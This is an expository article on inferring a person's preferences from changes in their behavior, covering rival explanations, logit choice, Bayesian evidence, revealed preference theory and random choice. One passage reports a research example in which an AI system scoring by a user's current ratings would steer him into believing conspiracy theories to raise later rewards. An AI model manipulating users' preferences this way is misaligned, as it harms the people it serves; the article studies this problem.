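# Using changes in a person's behavior across situations as evidence about their preferences

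## The inference from changed behavior and its rival explanations

Nobody can observe another person's preferences directly, so an observer has to infer them from what the person says and does. One common clue is that the person acts differently in two situations, and some difference between the situations seems to explain why. Economists use this inference to study consumers, psychologists study how people apply it to one another, and robotics researchers use it to teach machines from human examples.

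Suppose a person carries an empty can across a room to the bin. On one trip a shirt lies in the way, and the person walks over it. On another trip a drill lies in the same spot, and the person goes around it. Most onlookers would conclude that the drill matters to this person. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this example for a robot learning method that treats changed behavior as a clue to the person's preferences. In that version, the person steers a four-legged robot along the two routes.

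The detour is a behavioral shift, meaning a difference in what one person does, or how often they do it, between two situations that an observer compares. A preference is how a person ranks outcomes, which their choices may or may not reveal. Inferring the preference from the shift takes an argument that can fail in several places.

### Two meanings of "preference difference"

Peng and colleagues write that changes in behavior point to "differences in preferences". That phrase could mean two things. The person may have had one stable preference, such as keeping their feet off electronics, which affects their route when a drill is on the floor but not when a shirt is. Or the preference itself may have changed between the trips, so that the person would once have stepped over the drill but now will not. Peng and colleagues use the two routes to infer a stable preference for avoiding electronics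 that applies to both trips.

Models of sequential decisions make the contrast sharper. They describe each situation as a state (where the person stands, what is on the floor) and use a reward function to assign a number to each action in each state. If the person's preference is stable, stepping on the shirt and stepping on the drill have different numbers, and neither number changes over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) covers the other case, in which the person evaluates the same step in the same state differently at another time because their own cognitive state has changed.

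Economists have long disagreed about how often a change in tastes is needed to explain a change in behavior. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed to treat tastes as constant and to look for differences in prices and incomes whenever behavior differs. For example, they argue that people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it because listening builds skill. A practiced listener gets more appreciation out of an hour of music than a novice does, and so has more reason to listen even if the taste for appreciation hasn't changed.

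An observer who is free to redescribe what a person is "really" after can explain almost any change in behavior, once it has happened, without supposing that the person's tastes changed. With hunger, for example, the conclusion depends on how the observer defines the situation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lists hunger among the causes of changed preference, and distinguishes models in which valuation depends on such bodily conditions from models in which the parameters governing choice jump abruptly. If the observer counts hunger as part of the situation, a person can have the same preference when hungry and when full; otherwise, the preference has changed. The observer has to choose a definition before looking at the behavior.

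### The rivals

Chance is the simplest alternative explanation. The person has no view about drills, picks a path more or less at random, and happened to take a wider one on the second trip.

The person may also have had little choice. A constraint is a limit on what someone can do, including limits of skill, strength or money. Someone with a bad knee may be able to cross a flat shirt but not lift a foot over a drill. Differences in effort have a similar effect without ruling anything out. If a table stood beside the shirt and there was open floor beside the drill, going around the drill took less effort than going around the shirt.

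False belief and inattention are harder for an observer to detect. The person may wrongly think the drill is running, and would step over it if they knew it was off. Or they may not have noticed the shirt, and would have gone around that too. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a computer model that makes inferences about a diner walking through a small grid of streets. In one case the diner takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe on a day when the noodle shop is closed. The diner may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed, taken the long route to avoid a tempting donut store, or just chosen erratically. These explanations imply quite different preferences, and one walk is not enough to tell which is right. Allowing for temptation can even reverse the obvious conclusion. When the diner ends up at the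 donut store on two outings out of three, the model still gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the cafe.

A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented that affects what people choose but not what they prefer. Suppose a strip of tape on the floor curves around the drill, and the person follows it out of habit, knowing it means nothing. Without the tape, they would walk straight. In surveys and experiments, the frame is often how a question is asked. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates a person's underlying commitments from the process that turns them into answers, and points out that either or both could cause answers to vary with how the question is asked.

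Chance and framing are easy to confuse. In the best-known evidence of this kind, more people favor the safer of two gambles when asked to choose between them than when asked what each is worth to them. Many took this as a sign that people have no stable preferences to measure. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) reexamined 747 experiments and found this gap in roughly 70 to 80% of them. But a gap can appear even if everyone's preferences are stable, because people differ and the two ways of asking may be noisy to different degrees. Once they allowed for that, 80 to 90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences. However, comparing group totals is a weak test. Where the data linked each person's choices to their own valuations, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groupings. This stronger test assumes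 that tastes and noise both follow bell-shaped distributions, and a rejection could mean that this assumption is wrong.

The remaining rival explanation is that the preference itself changed. Suppose a month passed between the two trips, and in that month the person took up woodworking and came to care about tools. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes this from learning. A person who learns that drill bits are sharp changes what they expect to happen if they step on one, but they dislike cut feet as much as before. When a person's values change, the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one.

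### Utility and the logit choice rule

To compare these explanations, an observer has to say how probable the detour would be under each. That takes a model of how preferences become actions. Utility is a number given to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers; the reward function is its counterpart in sequential decisions. If people always took the option with the highest utility, a single lapse would refute a preference. Most models therefore allow lapses, and the most common way to do so is the logit choice rule, in which better options are chosen more often but not always:

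$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\mu U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\mu U_k}}$$

Here $P(j)$ is the probability of choosing option $j$ out of $n$ options, $U_j$ is its utility, and $\mu$ is the scale, which multiplies the utilities. The odds of choosing one option over another grow exponentially with the difference between their utilities. When the scale is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it rises without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Choices alone do not determine the scale separately from the utilities (Transport and Mobility Laboratory, *Multinomial logit*, lecture slides), so modelers commonly set it to 1.

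Suppose the scale is 1 and the straight path beats the detour by 1.39 units of utility, only because it is shorter. Someone indifferent to drills then takes the detour with probability 0.2. If avoiding the drill adds 3.58 units to the detour's utility, the probability rises to 0.9.

Models of this kind also separate the person from the environment, which consists of the available actions, their consequences and the discount on later rewards. Moving the table changes the environment, while taking up woodworking changes the person's reward function.

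Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, use the logit rule in reverse to infer utilities from choices. They assign a prior probability to each set of utilities, calculate how probable the observed choice would be under each set, and update by Bayes's rule.

### How much a detour shows

The likelihood ratio for two explanations is the probability of the observation under one divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

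In an invented example, a person takes a detour with probability 0.9 if they want to avoid drills and 0.2 if they do not care, and the observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that they want to avoid them. The starting odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. One detour raises the odds to about 1.93, a probability of about 0.66. Three independent detours multiply the starting odds by 4.5 three times, raising them to about 39, a probability of about 0.975.

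Jern and colleagues also assume that repeated choices are independent, meaning that once the utilities are fixed, one choice does not affect the next. If a person goes around the drill once and then takes the same path out of habit, the three detours give the observer less evidence than three independent choices would.

The 0.2 matters as much as the 0.9. Jern and colleagues illustrate this with bags of candy. Taking a bag of four different candies over a bag with one shows almost nothing about a person's liking for any particular candy in it, since nearly anybody would do the same, but taking a single candy over a bag of four others shows a strong liking for it. Psychologists call it pseudo-diagnostic inference when an observer considers only how well the behavior fits the trait they have in mind and not how well it fits the alternatives. An example is an onlooker who reasons, "a person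 who cares about drills would go around, and this person went around."

Another rival explanation is that the person cannot step over the drill. A detour has probability 0.9 under this explanation too (the other 0.1 might cover shoving the drill aside with a foot), so the likelihood ratio between preference and constraint is 1, and repeated detours do not help distinguish them. If the 0.7 that went to "does not care" is split into 0.1 for "cannot step over it" and 0.6 for "able to, and does not care", three detours bring the probability of a preference to about 0.74 instead of 0.975. Further detours never raise it above 0.75, because they rule out indifference but leave the odds of preference to constraint at three to one.

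A block of scrap wood the size of the drill would help far more in telling these explanations apart. A person who merely dislikes stepping on drills should usually walk over the block, with probability 0.8 on these figures, and a person with a bad knee should usually go around it. If the person walks over the block after the three detours, the probability that they have a preference about drills rises from 0.74 to about 0.94. If they go around it, the probability falls to about 0.40.

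The block helps rule out only this rival explanation, and each of the others needs its own test. Repeating the trip helps rule out chance. To test for a false belief, the observer can tell the person that the drill is switched off and see whether the route changes. To test for framing, the observer can remove the tape and look for the same change. To test for a changed preference, the observer has to compare the person's routes on two dates, with the same drill in the same spot.

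The underlying problem is identification, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer under stated assumptions. Even unlimited trips past the drill do not identify the preference if the knee remains a possible explanation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes the problem in general form by splitting a person's behavior into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever process, rational or not, turns the rewards into actions. Many different pairs of reward function and planner produce the same behavior, so an observer who can already predict every action learns nothing by watching longer. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) gives an extreme example. If every reward is reversed and the person always does the worst thing available, the predicted behavior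 is the same. The person with the can would then want to tread on the drill but always act against that preference. This is implausible, but no record of routes refutes it. Ruling it out takes an assumption that people are at least roughly competent at getting what they want.

Experimenters also cannot easily check such assumptions, because they have no independent record of a real subject's true reward function. Researchers with a mistaken idea of their subjects' biases could therefore go on being mistaken. *Human irrationality* (2021) tests reward inference on simulated people for this reason.

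### When an expected shift does not happen

The same arithmetic applies when the person walks straight over the drill. On the original figures, this has probability 0.1 if they want to avoid drills and 0.8 if they do not care, a ratio of one to eight. Seeing it once lowers the probability that they want to avoid drills from 0.3 to about 0.05. Walking straight once is stronger evidence than detouring once, so if the person does each once, the probability is about 0.19, below the initial 0.3.

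The absence of a shift is stronger evidence the more confidently the observer expected one. If even people who dislike stepping on drills went around them only 30% of the time, a straight walk would lower the probability slightly, from 0.3 to about 0.27.

People also sometimes mistake which way the evidence points. Read the Sequences, a collection of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses Earl Warren's 1942 argument that the lack of sabotage on the American west coast was a sign of a hidden network of saboteurs waiting to act. Such a network might hold back, but an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there is no network, so it was evidence against Warren's suspicion.

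It is also easy to infer too much from unchanged behavior. Peng and colleagues' method assumes that a person has no hidden preference when their two routes show no unexplained difference. That is reasonable if the person walks over both the shirt and the drill, but someone who walks around both also shows no difference between the trips and may care about both objects.

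## Stable and changed preferences in revealed preference theory

If a shopper buys less coffee after its price doubles, few people would conclude that the shopper likes coffee less. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to make such judgments precise, which grew into revealed preference theory. In this theory, a budget is the set of all baskets of goods that a person could afford at given prices. When the person buys one basket in the budget instead of another, an observer infers that they like the first at least as much as the second. One purchase cannot show whether the preference is stable, but with purchases at several different prices and incomes, the observer can check whether a single ranking of baskets fits them all.

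### The axioms and Afriat's theorem

Let $x^i$ be the basket the person buys in situation $i$, written as a list of quantities, and let $p^i$ be the prices in that situation. Then $p^i \cdot x^j$ is what basket $x^j$ would cost at the prices of situation $i$. Economists call $x^i$ directly revealed preferred to $x^j$ if $p^i \cdot x^i \ge p^i \cdot x^j$, meaning the person could have afforded $x^j$ when they bought $x^i$. The revealed preference is strict if $x^j$ would have cost less than $x^i$ at those prices.

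The weak axiom says that two different baskets cannot each be directly revealed preferred to the other:

$$\text{if } x^i \neq x^j \text{ and } p^i \cdot x^i \ge p^i \cdot x^j, \text{ then } p^j \cdot x^j < p^j \cdot x^i$$

If the person bought $x^i$ when they could have afforded $x^j$, then $x^i$ must have been too expensive when they bought $x^j$.

Because the weak axiom looks only at pairs, it can miss a loop in which someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The generalized axiom covers loops of any length. It counts $x^i$ as revealed preferred to $x^j$ if a chain of direct comparisons leads from one to the other, and then requires

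$$p^j \cdot x^j \le p^j \cdot x^i$$

so that $x^i$ cost at least as much as $x^j$ when the person bought $x^j$. It also allows ties, which the weak axiom does not: someone who likes two equally expensive baskets equally well may buy either.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is all an observer needs to check. A finite record of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom if and only if there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function for which every purchase was the best the person could afford. ("Concave" means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.) An equivalent condition is that there are numbers $u^i$ and positive numbers $\lambda^i$ such that, for every pair of situations,

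$$u^j \le u^i + \lambda^i \, p^i \cdot (x^j - x^i)$$

Here $u^i$ is the utility of basket $x^i$ and $\lambda^i$ is the utility of an extra dollar in situation $i$. The word "increasing" rules out indifference between all baskets. A person with that preference could buy anything at any time, so if the theorem allowed it, every record would pass.

### A worked example

Suppose a shopper buys bags of coffee and boxes of tea. The table gives their purchases in March and April, and a second version of April that differs only in the price of coffee.

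| | Coffee price | Tea price | Coffee bought | Tea bought | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $4 | $4 | 5 | 5 | $40 |
| April | $8 | $4 | 3 | 6 | $48 |
| April, altered | $1 | $4 | 3 | 6 | $27 |

In the first two rows, the April basket would have cost $36 at March prices, so the shopper could have bought it in March but chose the March basket. At April prices the March basket would have cost $60, which is more than the $48 they spent. The record therefore contains only one comparison, in favor of the March basket, and nothing contradicts it. A shopper who ranks baskets by multiplying the bags of coffee by the boxes of tea would make exactly these purchases, because 25 is the highest product that $40 could buy in March and 18 is the highest that $48 could buy in April. Afriat's inequalities are also easy to satisfy. With both $\lambda$s set to 1, the utility of the March basket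 must exceed that of the April basket by at least 4 and at most 12, so utilities of 8 and 0 satisfy them.

If coffee costs $1 in April instead and both baskets stay the same, the April basket costs $27 and the March basket would have cost $25 that month. In each month, the shopper turned down the other month's basket even though it was cheaper. Afriat's inequalities become $u^{A} \le u^{M} - 4\lambda^{M}$ and $u^{M} \le u^{A} - 2\lambda^{A}$. Adding them gives $0 \le -4\lambda^{M} - 2\lambda^{A}$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive, so no stable preference of the kind Afriat describes explains these purchases. The shopper may have changed their tastes, misread a price tag, or had tea-drinking guests in April.

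The multiplication rule is only one of many rankings that fit the original record. In *Revealing Preferences Graphically*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues use Hal Varian's method to work out how much they can infer about a person's preferences from a consistent record. For any new basket, the method identifies the baskets that the person must like better and those that they must like less. Between these is a region of baskets whose ranking against the new one can't be determined from the record. More purchases on varied budgets usually shrink that region.

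### Measuring how far choices miss consistency

Most people's records contain at least a few violations, so a pass or fail is not very informative. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. It multiplies every budget by a number $e$ between 0 and 1, and counts $x^i$ as directly revealed preferred to $x^j$ only if $e \, p^i \cdot x^i \ge p^i \cdot x^j$. The index is the largest $e$ at which the violations disappear. In the altered example, the conflict disappears once the April budget shrinks from $27 to just under $25, which gives an index of 25/27, or about 0.93. Shrinking the March budget until the April basket was out of reach would also remove the conflict, but the budget would have to fall further, to 0.90 of its original size. Choi, Fisman and colleagues interpret the shortfall from 1 as an upper limit on the share of money a person wastes through inconsistent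 choices, here about 7%.

A high index is impressive only if the person could easily have scored a low one, which requires budgets that cross. Suppose prices stay the same and a shopper's income rises. The new budget contains all of the old one, and a shopper who spends everything will buy a basket they could not afford before. Their two purchases cannot conflict, even if their tastes have reversed. When budget lines cross, each budget contains baskets that the other does not, and the shopper's choices can conflict.

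Experimenters can make sure that budgets cross. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) gave 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, 50 budgets each. In each round, subjects divided a budget between two accounts, and only the tokens in one randomly chosen account counted. One account was usually cheaper than the other, so subjects had to trade a higher average payoff against the risk of ending up with little. At the end, they received the payoff from one randomly chosen round. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) reports that these subjects had an average index of 0.954, and that 60 of the 93 scored above 0.95.

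To see whether people could do this well by luck, Choi, Fisman and colleagues simulated 25,000 subjects who chose at random. Their average index was 0.60, and none scored above 0.95. The test is much easier to pass by luck when there are fewer choices. When the simulated subjects made 10 choices each, about 20% were perfectly consistent and 37% scored above 0.95. With 25 choices, those figures were 4.3% and 14.3%.

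The Berkeley data also contain large shifts in behavior that do not make a person inconsistent. One subject put everything into the cheaper account when the prices were far apart, as if risk did not matter, but split the tokens almost evenly when the prices were close, as if unwilling to take any risk. A single preference that gives extra weight to the worse of the two outcomes can produce this kind of switch. The researchers fitted a model of such preferences to 80 subjects and found some extra weight on the worse outcome in 56 of them, although the model explained this subject's even splits poorly.

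In the Dutch study, which Choi, Kariv and colleagues published in 2014, 1,182 adults from a panel built to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands completed 25 rounds online, with the two accounts equally likely. The 2013 working paper gives an average index of 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's violations. This is lower than the average at Berkeley, even though 25 budgets give a person fewer chances to contradict themselves than 50. Younger, richer and better-educated people were more consistent. An index one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19% more household wealth, and adding controls for income, education and other differences changed this little. The researchers see the index as a sign of general decision-making ability. If they are right, many of the violations came from difficulty with the task, and the subjects'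 tastes need not have changed.

Consistent choices can still be poor ones. In the Dutch study, 29 people put almost everything into the same account every time, even when the other account was cheaper and equally likely to pay out. They violated no axiom, because a person who cared only about tokens in that account would do the same. To detect such choices, the researchers combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the two accounts were swapped. The average index then fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

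### How to describe what people choose

The coffee example describes a basket only by how many bags and boxes it contains. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's goals, values or norms. In his example, a dinner guest takes nothing when only one apple is left in the fruit basket, but would take that same apple if there were a second one. Judged by the choices alone, this reversal between the apple and nothing looks as inconsistent as the altered April.

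The contradiction disappears if "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different outcomes. The guest most prefers to take an apple and leave one, then to take nothing, then to take the last apple. This description also predicts that a polite guest will leave the last pear too, and will feel free to take the last apple once everyone else has gone home. If the guest still leaves the apple then, politeness is probably not the reason.

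Stigler and Becker's approach of holding tastes fixed also relies on redescription. In their music example, people want appreciation, and practice lowers its effective price. Someone who listens more every year is then buying more of something whose price has fallen, much as our shopper might buy more coffee after a price cut. Stigler and Becker use constant tastes as a rule for doing research and did not set out to measure whether tastes are constant. The rule is difficult to apply to music because the effective price of appreciation can't be observed directly. An observer whose only evidence of greater skill is that the person listens more has only renamed the change in taste. They would need a separate measure of skill, such as how well the person can tell two performances apart.

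A general objection is that observers can make any behavior consistent if they may describe outcomes as finely as they like. They could even include the frame in the outcome and say that a person who follows a meaningless strip of tape prefers taped routes.

Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014) prove a version of this objection in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*. They imagine Alice, who chooses which political blogs to read and knows that someone is watching. She has a fixed ranking of the blogs, but she also cares about what her choices reveal, and she always prefers to reveal less. Despite these seemingly strong assumptions, any set of choices Alice might make is compatible with any ranking she might have, so the observer learns nothing about her ranking, even if the observer decides which blogs to offer her.

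If Alice picks blog A when the only alternative is B, she reveals that she ranks A above B. If she picks A from a menu of A, B and C, she also reveals that she ranks A above C. Since Alice cares about what she reveals, these are different outcomes for her, even though she reads the same blog. Each menu gives her a different set of outcomes, so her choices cannot conflict. This still holds if Alice believes that the observer knows she cares about privacy.

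Testing becomes possible again when the observer assumes more about how privacy matters. In an additive model, Alice gets utility $u(x)$ from reading blog $x$, minus a cost $v(x,y)$ for each blog $y$ that she reveals she ranks below it. Suppose she makes these six choices:

| Menu | Choice | Choice after blog D joins the menu |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | A |
| B, C | C | B |
| A, C | A | C |

In the first row, adding D makes Alice switch from B to A. Under the additive model, this can happen only if she minds revealing that she ranks B above D more than revealing that she ranks A above D, so $v(B,D) > v(A,D)$. Likewise, the second row gives $v(C,D) > v(B,D)$, and the third gives $v(A,D) > v(C,D)$. These inequalities form a cycle, so no values of $v$ satisfy all three. Cummings and colleagues use this pattern to show that choices can refute the additive model, although choices could not refute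 the more general model, in which Alice's concern for privacy might take almost any form.

The objection applies to unlimited redescription, but not to all redescription. An observer who explains a shift by a hidden concern has to say in advance how that concern works and what behavior would rule it out. But this restriction is itself an assumption. If Alice makes the six choices above, perhaps her privacy concerns are not additive.

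### Choices and beliefs

Another menu example comes from Luce and Raiffa (1957). A diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. The diner may infer that a restaurant serving frog's legs probably has a good chef, who is less likely to ruin a steak. Sen calls this the epistemic value of the menu. The diner liked a good steak best all along, but now thinks they are more likely to get one.

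The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that choices reveal preferences only together with beliefs. People act on what they want and on what they think will happen, so an observer needs to know about one to infer the other. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. Someone who looked only at his choice might conclude that he would rather die than live with her. For Hausman, preferences are a person's overall comparisons of the alternatives, which are states of mind that help cause choices. Choices can be good evidence about preferences if the observer also has evidence about the person's beliefs.

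Subjects in the budget experiments are told the odds in order to fix their beliefs, but this works only if they understand and believe what they are told. The 29 Dutch participants who always favored one account may have thought that the computer would pick it more often. If so, their choices would reflect an ordinary preference for more money and a mistake about the odds. More data on how they divided their points would not distinguish the two explanations, but asking them which account they expected the computer to pick might.

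### Preferences that really change

Choi, Kariv and colleagues write utility as $U(x_1, x_2; \omega)$, where $\omega$ is anything unrecorded that affects the person's ranking, such as a mood or a point of comparison. The person's choices satisfy the generalized axiom as long as $\omega$ stays the same, but may violate it if $\omega$ changes.

A record of choices can also pass the test when the person's preferences have changed. In the original coffee example, the shopper could have come to like coffee less in April and still bought exactly what the table shows, because the higher price would have hidden the change. Passing the test therefore shows only that one stable preference could explain the record.

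The timing of violations can help distinguish a change in preferences from erratic choice. If someone's tastes changed once, in June, their choices should be consistent before June and consistent after it, so every conflict should involve choices from both periods. Erratic choices would also produce conflicts within each period. The observer should have an independent reason for picking the date, such as the person taking up a new hobby then, because a search through enough dates is likely to find one that fits by chance. Each period also needs plenty of choices, because a short record can easily be free of conflicts even when choices are erratic.

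Psychologists have found several ways that preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* reviews experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. This happens most when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A person who first walks around a drill by chance could therefore come to prefer that route, and an observer who sees them take it again would be wrong to assume they preferred it from the start. People also often plan to wait for a larger reward, then take a smaller one when it is available immediately. Whether this counts as a change in preferences depends again on how we describe the preference. Their ranking of the same two rewards on the same two dates has changed, but they may have followed one constant rule about how much delay matters.

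AI researchers have taken up preference change because software that learns what people want can also affect what they want. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call for joint research on how this happens. They distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and point out that people have views about how their preferences should form. In their framework, behavior and preferences influence each other, and both depend on a person's abilities and surroundings.

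In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues ask what an AI system should aim for if a person's reward function can change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown one at −100, but once he has become a believer, he rates it at +100. If the system scores each moment by Bob's ratings at the time and plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to turn him into a believer, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. A system that always used Bob's initial ratings would leave him alone. But if Bob started as a believer, that system would keep him one, and pull him back if he later changed his mind.

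They compare eight such rules and find problems with all of them. Some reward influence that the person may not want, and others are so cautious that the system often can't do anything. One cautious rule allows the system to act only if every version of the person that could arise would do at least as well as if the system had done nothing.

The analysis assumes that the designer knows Bob's reward functions and how they change. In practice, a system would have to learn them from his behavior. Carroll and colleagues note that its designer would first have to decide what belongs to Bob's cognitive state and what belongs to his situation. The dinner guest and the hungry shopper raise the same question. Treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the situation would give him one fixed reward function for both versions of him, but it would not settle which version the system should serve.

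Two papers from 2026 build on this work. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that designers should regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, not only satisfy the preferences people have now. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* applies the concern to whole societies, and warns that a system closely fitted to its users' past preferences will suit them less and less as norms change.

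Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how stable people's answers are over several days. The 404 participants each completed three to five sessions, choosing 60 times per session which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the cases came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order each time. On average, participants changed their answers to these repeated cases about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They changed more often when the choice was hard for them, meaning that a model fitted to their other answers gave the two patients similar scores.

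The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a weak correlation of −0.12). Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone often cannot distinguish between these explanations, even over several sessions, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

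Their main measure combines reversals within a session and reversals between sessions, but separating them could reveal somewhat more. Someone who gives two different answers to the same case in one sitting has probably not revised their values in between, so the within-session rate gives a rough baseline for chance and inattention. Reversals between sessions would point to a change in preferences only to the extent that they were more frequent than this baseline.

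## Random variation in choices

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Keswani's participants did this with questions about kidney patients, and economists have found the same with gambles for money. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (Hey and Orme, 1994), one of many experiments in which people contradicted their earlier choices, subjects were given the same 100 choices between pairs of gambles on two occasions. So before an observer treats a change in behavior between two situations as evidence about preferences, they need to know how often the person would have switched if the situation had stayed the same.

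### How often people switch

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, measured random variation in the choices of 80 students in Los Angeles. Each question offered two lotteries that paid according to the roll of a four-sided die. In some questions one lottery was clearly better, such as 100 tokens for certain against a lottery that paid 20 on three faces and 101 on the fourth. In the four questions that the researchers called hard, neither lottery was clearly better. For example, one paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the other paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. The students answered ten questions three times each, with other questions in between, and nobody told them that questions would repeat.

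In this part, 90% of the students switched at least once. Almost all the switching was on hard questions. Between 39 and 51% of students gave mixed answers to each hard question, and at most 6% did so on any other question.

People were less erratic than the 90% figure suggests. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025) and found that students chose the same lottery all three times in over 78% of cases. In their own experiment, 103 students in Zurich faced 37 pairs of lotteries four times each and were consistent in 81% of cases. They switched on about half of the hard pairs, 1.5% of the easy ones, and 16% of a new set designed to fall between the two in difficulty.

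More repetitions also give people more chances to switch. Someone who picks one option 84% of the time, independently on each try, has about a 50% chance of giving mixed answers over four tries, but only a 27% chance over two. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews an experiment by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker in which subjects answered each question only twice, and 28% of them chose differently the second time.

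### Switching on purpose

Some people switch answers deliberately. In a later part of the Los Angeles experiment, the students answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing in advance that the questions would repeat. 71% still gave mixed answers to at least one question. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of the students who did so said it was on purpose, often to hedge or diversify. Adamo and Coricelli repeated the experiment in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice* and got similar figures, with 84% switching when the repetitions were far apart and 65% when they came in a row.

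The Los Angeles students could also sometimes pay one token (five cents) to have a computer flip a coin between the two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. Expected utility theory, in which people choose the gamble with the highest average utility, can't explain this. The average utility of a coin flip between two lotteries is halfway between theirs, so the flip is never better than the better lottery, and the fee makes it worse.

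It is less clear that deliberate mixing explains ordinary switching, where the repetitions are far apart. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this by later letting their Zurich students choose a mix directly. For each pair, a student could have the first lottery with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, the same proportions that four repeated choices can produce. The students chose a true mix 945 times, but it matched the proportions in their earlier choices only 15% of the time. To match exactly, a student would have had to keep count across more than a hundred other choices, but if people had been switching to get a particular mix, the two should still have agreed more often.

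Some switching is clearly due to mistakes. In Adamo and Coricelli's experiment, 24% of participants switched on questions where one lottery was better by any reasonable standard, so mixing could only leave them worse off. In the original experiment, the figure was 6%.

Whether a person switched choices by mistake or on purpose often matters little to someone trying to infer a preference from the switch. In both cases, the person would have switched even if the situation had not changed.

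### Why a shift needs a baseline

Suppose a person chooses A in one situation and B in another, and an observer thinks a preference about some difference between the situations would produce this pattern with probability 0.6. If the person normally chooses A and B equally often, random variation alone would produce the pattern with probability 0.25, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the preference is only 2.4. If they normally choose A 98% of the time, random variation alone would produce it with probability of about 0.02, and the ratio is about 30.

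Measuring the baseline is better than calculating it this way, since someone who mixes on purpose may choose B because they chose A last time. The measurement should also use choices of similar difficulty, because a low rate of switching on easy questions is weak evidence of how often the same person would switch on a hard one.

In a group, the direction of the switches also helps distinguish an effect of the situation from random variation. If nothing about the choice has changed, about as many people should switch from A to B as from B to A. If 20 people switch one way and 19 the other, the observer has no evidence that the situation mattered, although 39 people changed their choice. A split of 34 to 5 would be hard to attribute to random variation that is equally strong in both situations. But people may choose more erratically in one situation than in the other, and then the switches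 may not balance even if nobody's preferences changed.

### Random utility models

Economists usually describe erratic choice with a random utility model. The person chooses the option with the highest total utility at that moment, and the total for option $j$ is

$$U_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad U_j = \beta_1 x_{j1} + \beta_2 x_{j2} + \dots$$

The $x$'s are measured features of the option, such as its price, and the $\beta$'s are the weights the person puts on them. The term $\varepsilon_j$ covers everything else that affects the choice, and varies from one occasion to the next. It can include a lapse of attention or a passing mood, but also something the person consistently cares about that the observer failed to record.

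Under this model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in utility, because it takes less noise to reverse their order. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* illustrates this with a task that has right answers. In each of 6,100 trials, one subject saw two colored boxes and clicked the one that seemed redder. The subject was wrong 9% of the time, and the error rate fell as the difference between the colors grew.

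The logit choice rule follows if the $\varepsilon$'s are independent and have a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution, called the extreme value distribution. The scale $\mu$ is then inversely proportional to the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise:

$$\mu = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}$$

Doubling the spread of the noise therefore halves the scale.

### The scale problem

An analyst cannot separate the scale from the utilities using choices alone, so each estimated coefficient is a true weight times the scale. Two situations can therefore give different coefficients even if the person's preferences are identical in both. For example, if A is better than B by 2 units of utility, a person chooses A 88% of the time at a scale of 1, but only 73% at a scale of 0.5.

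The effect of scale is easier to spot with two or more features. Suppose an observer records a person's routes past a drill on many mornings and evenings. The morning coefficients are 2 for avoiding the drill and −1 for each extra meter of walking, so the person would walk up to two extra meters to avoid it. If both coefficients halve in the evening, to 1 and −0.5, the person would still walk up to two extra meters. This is what would happen if the person were tired and choosing more erratically.

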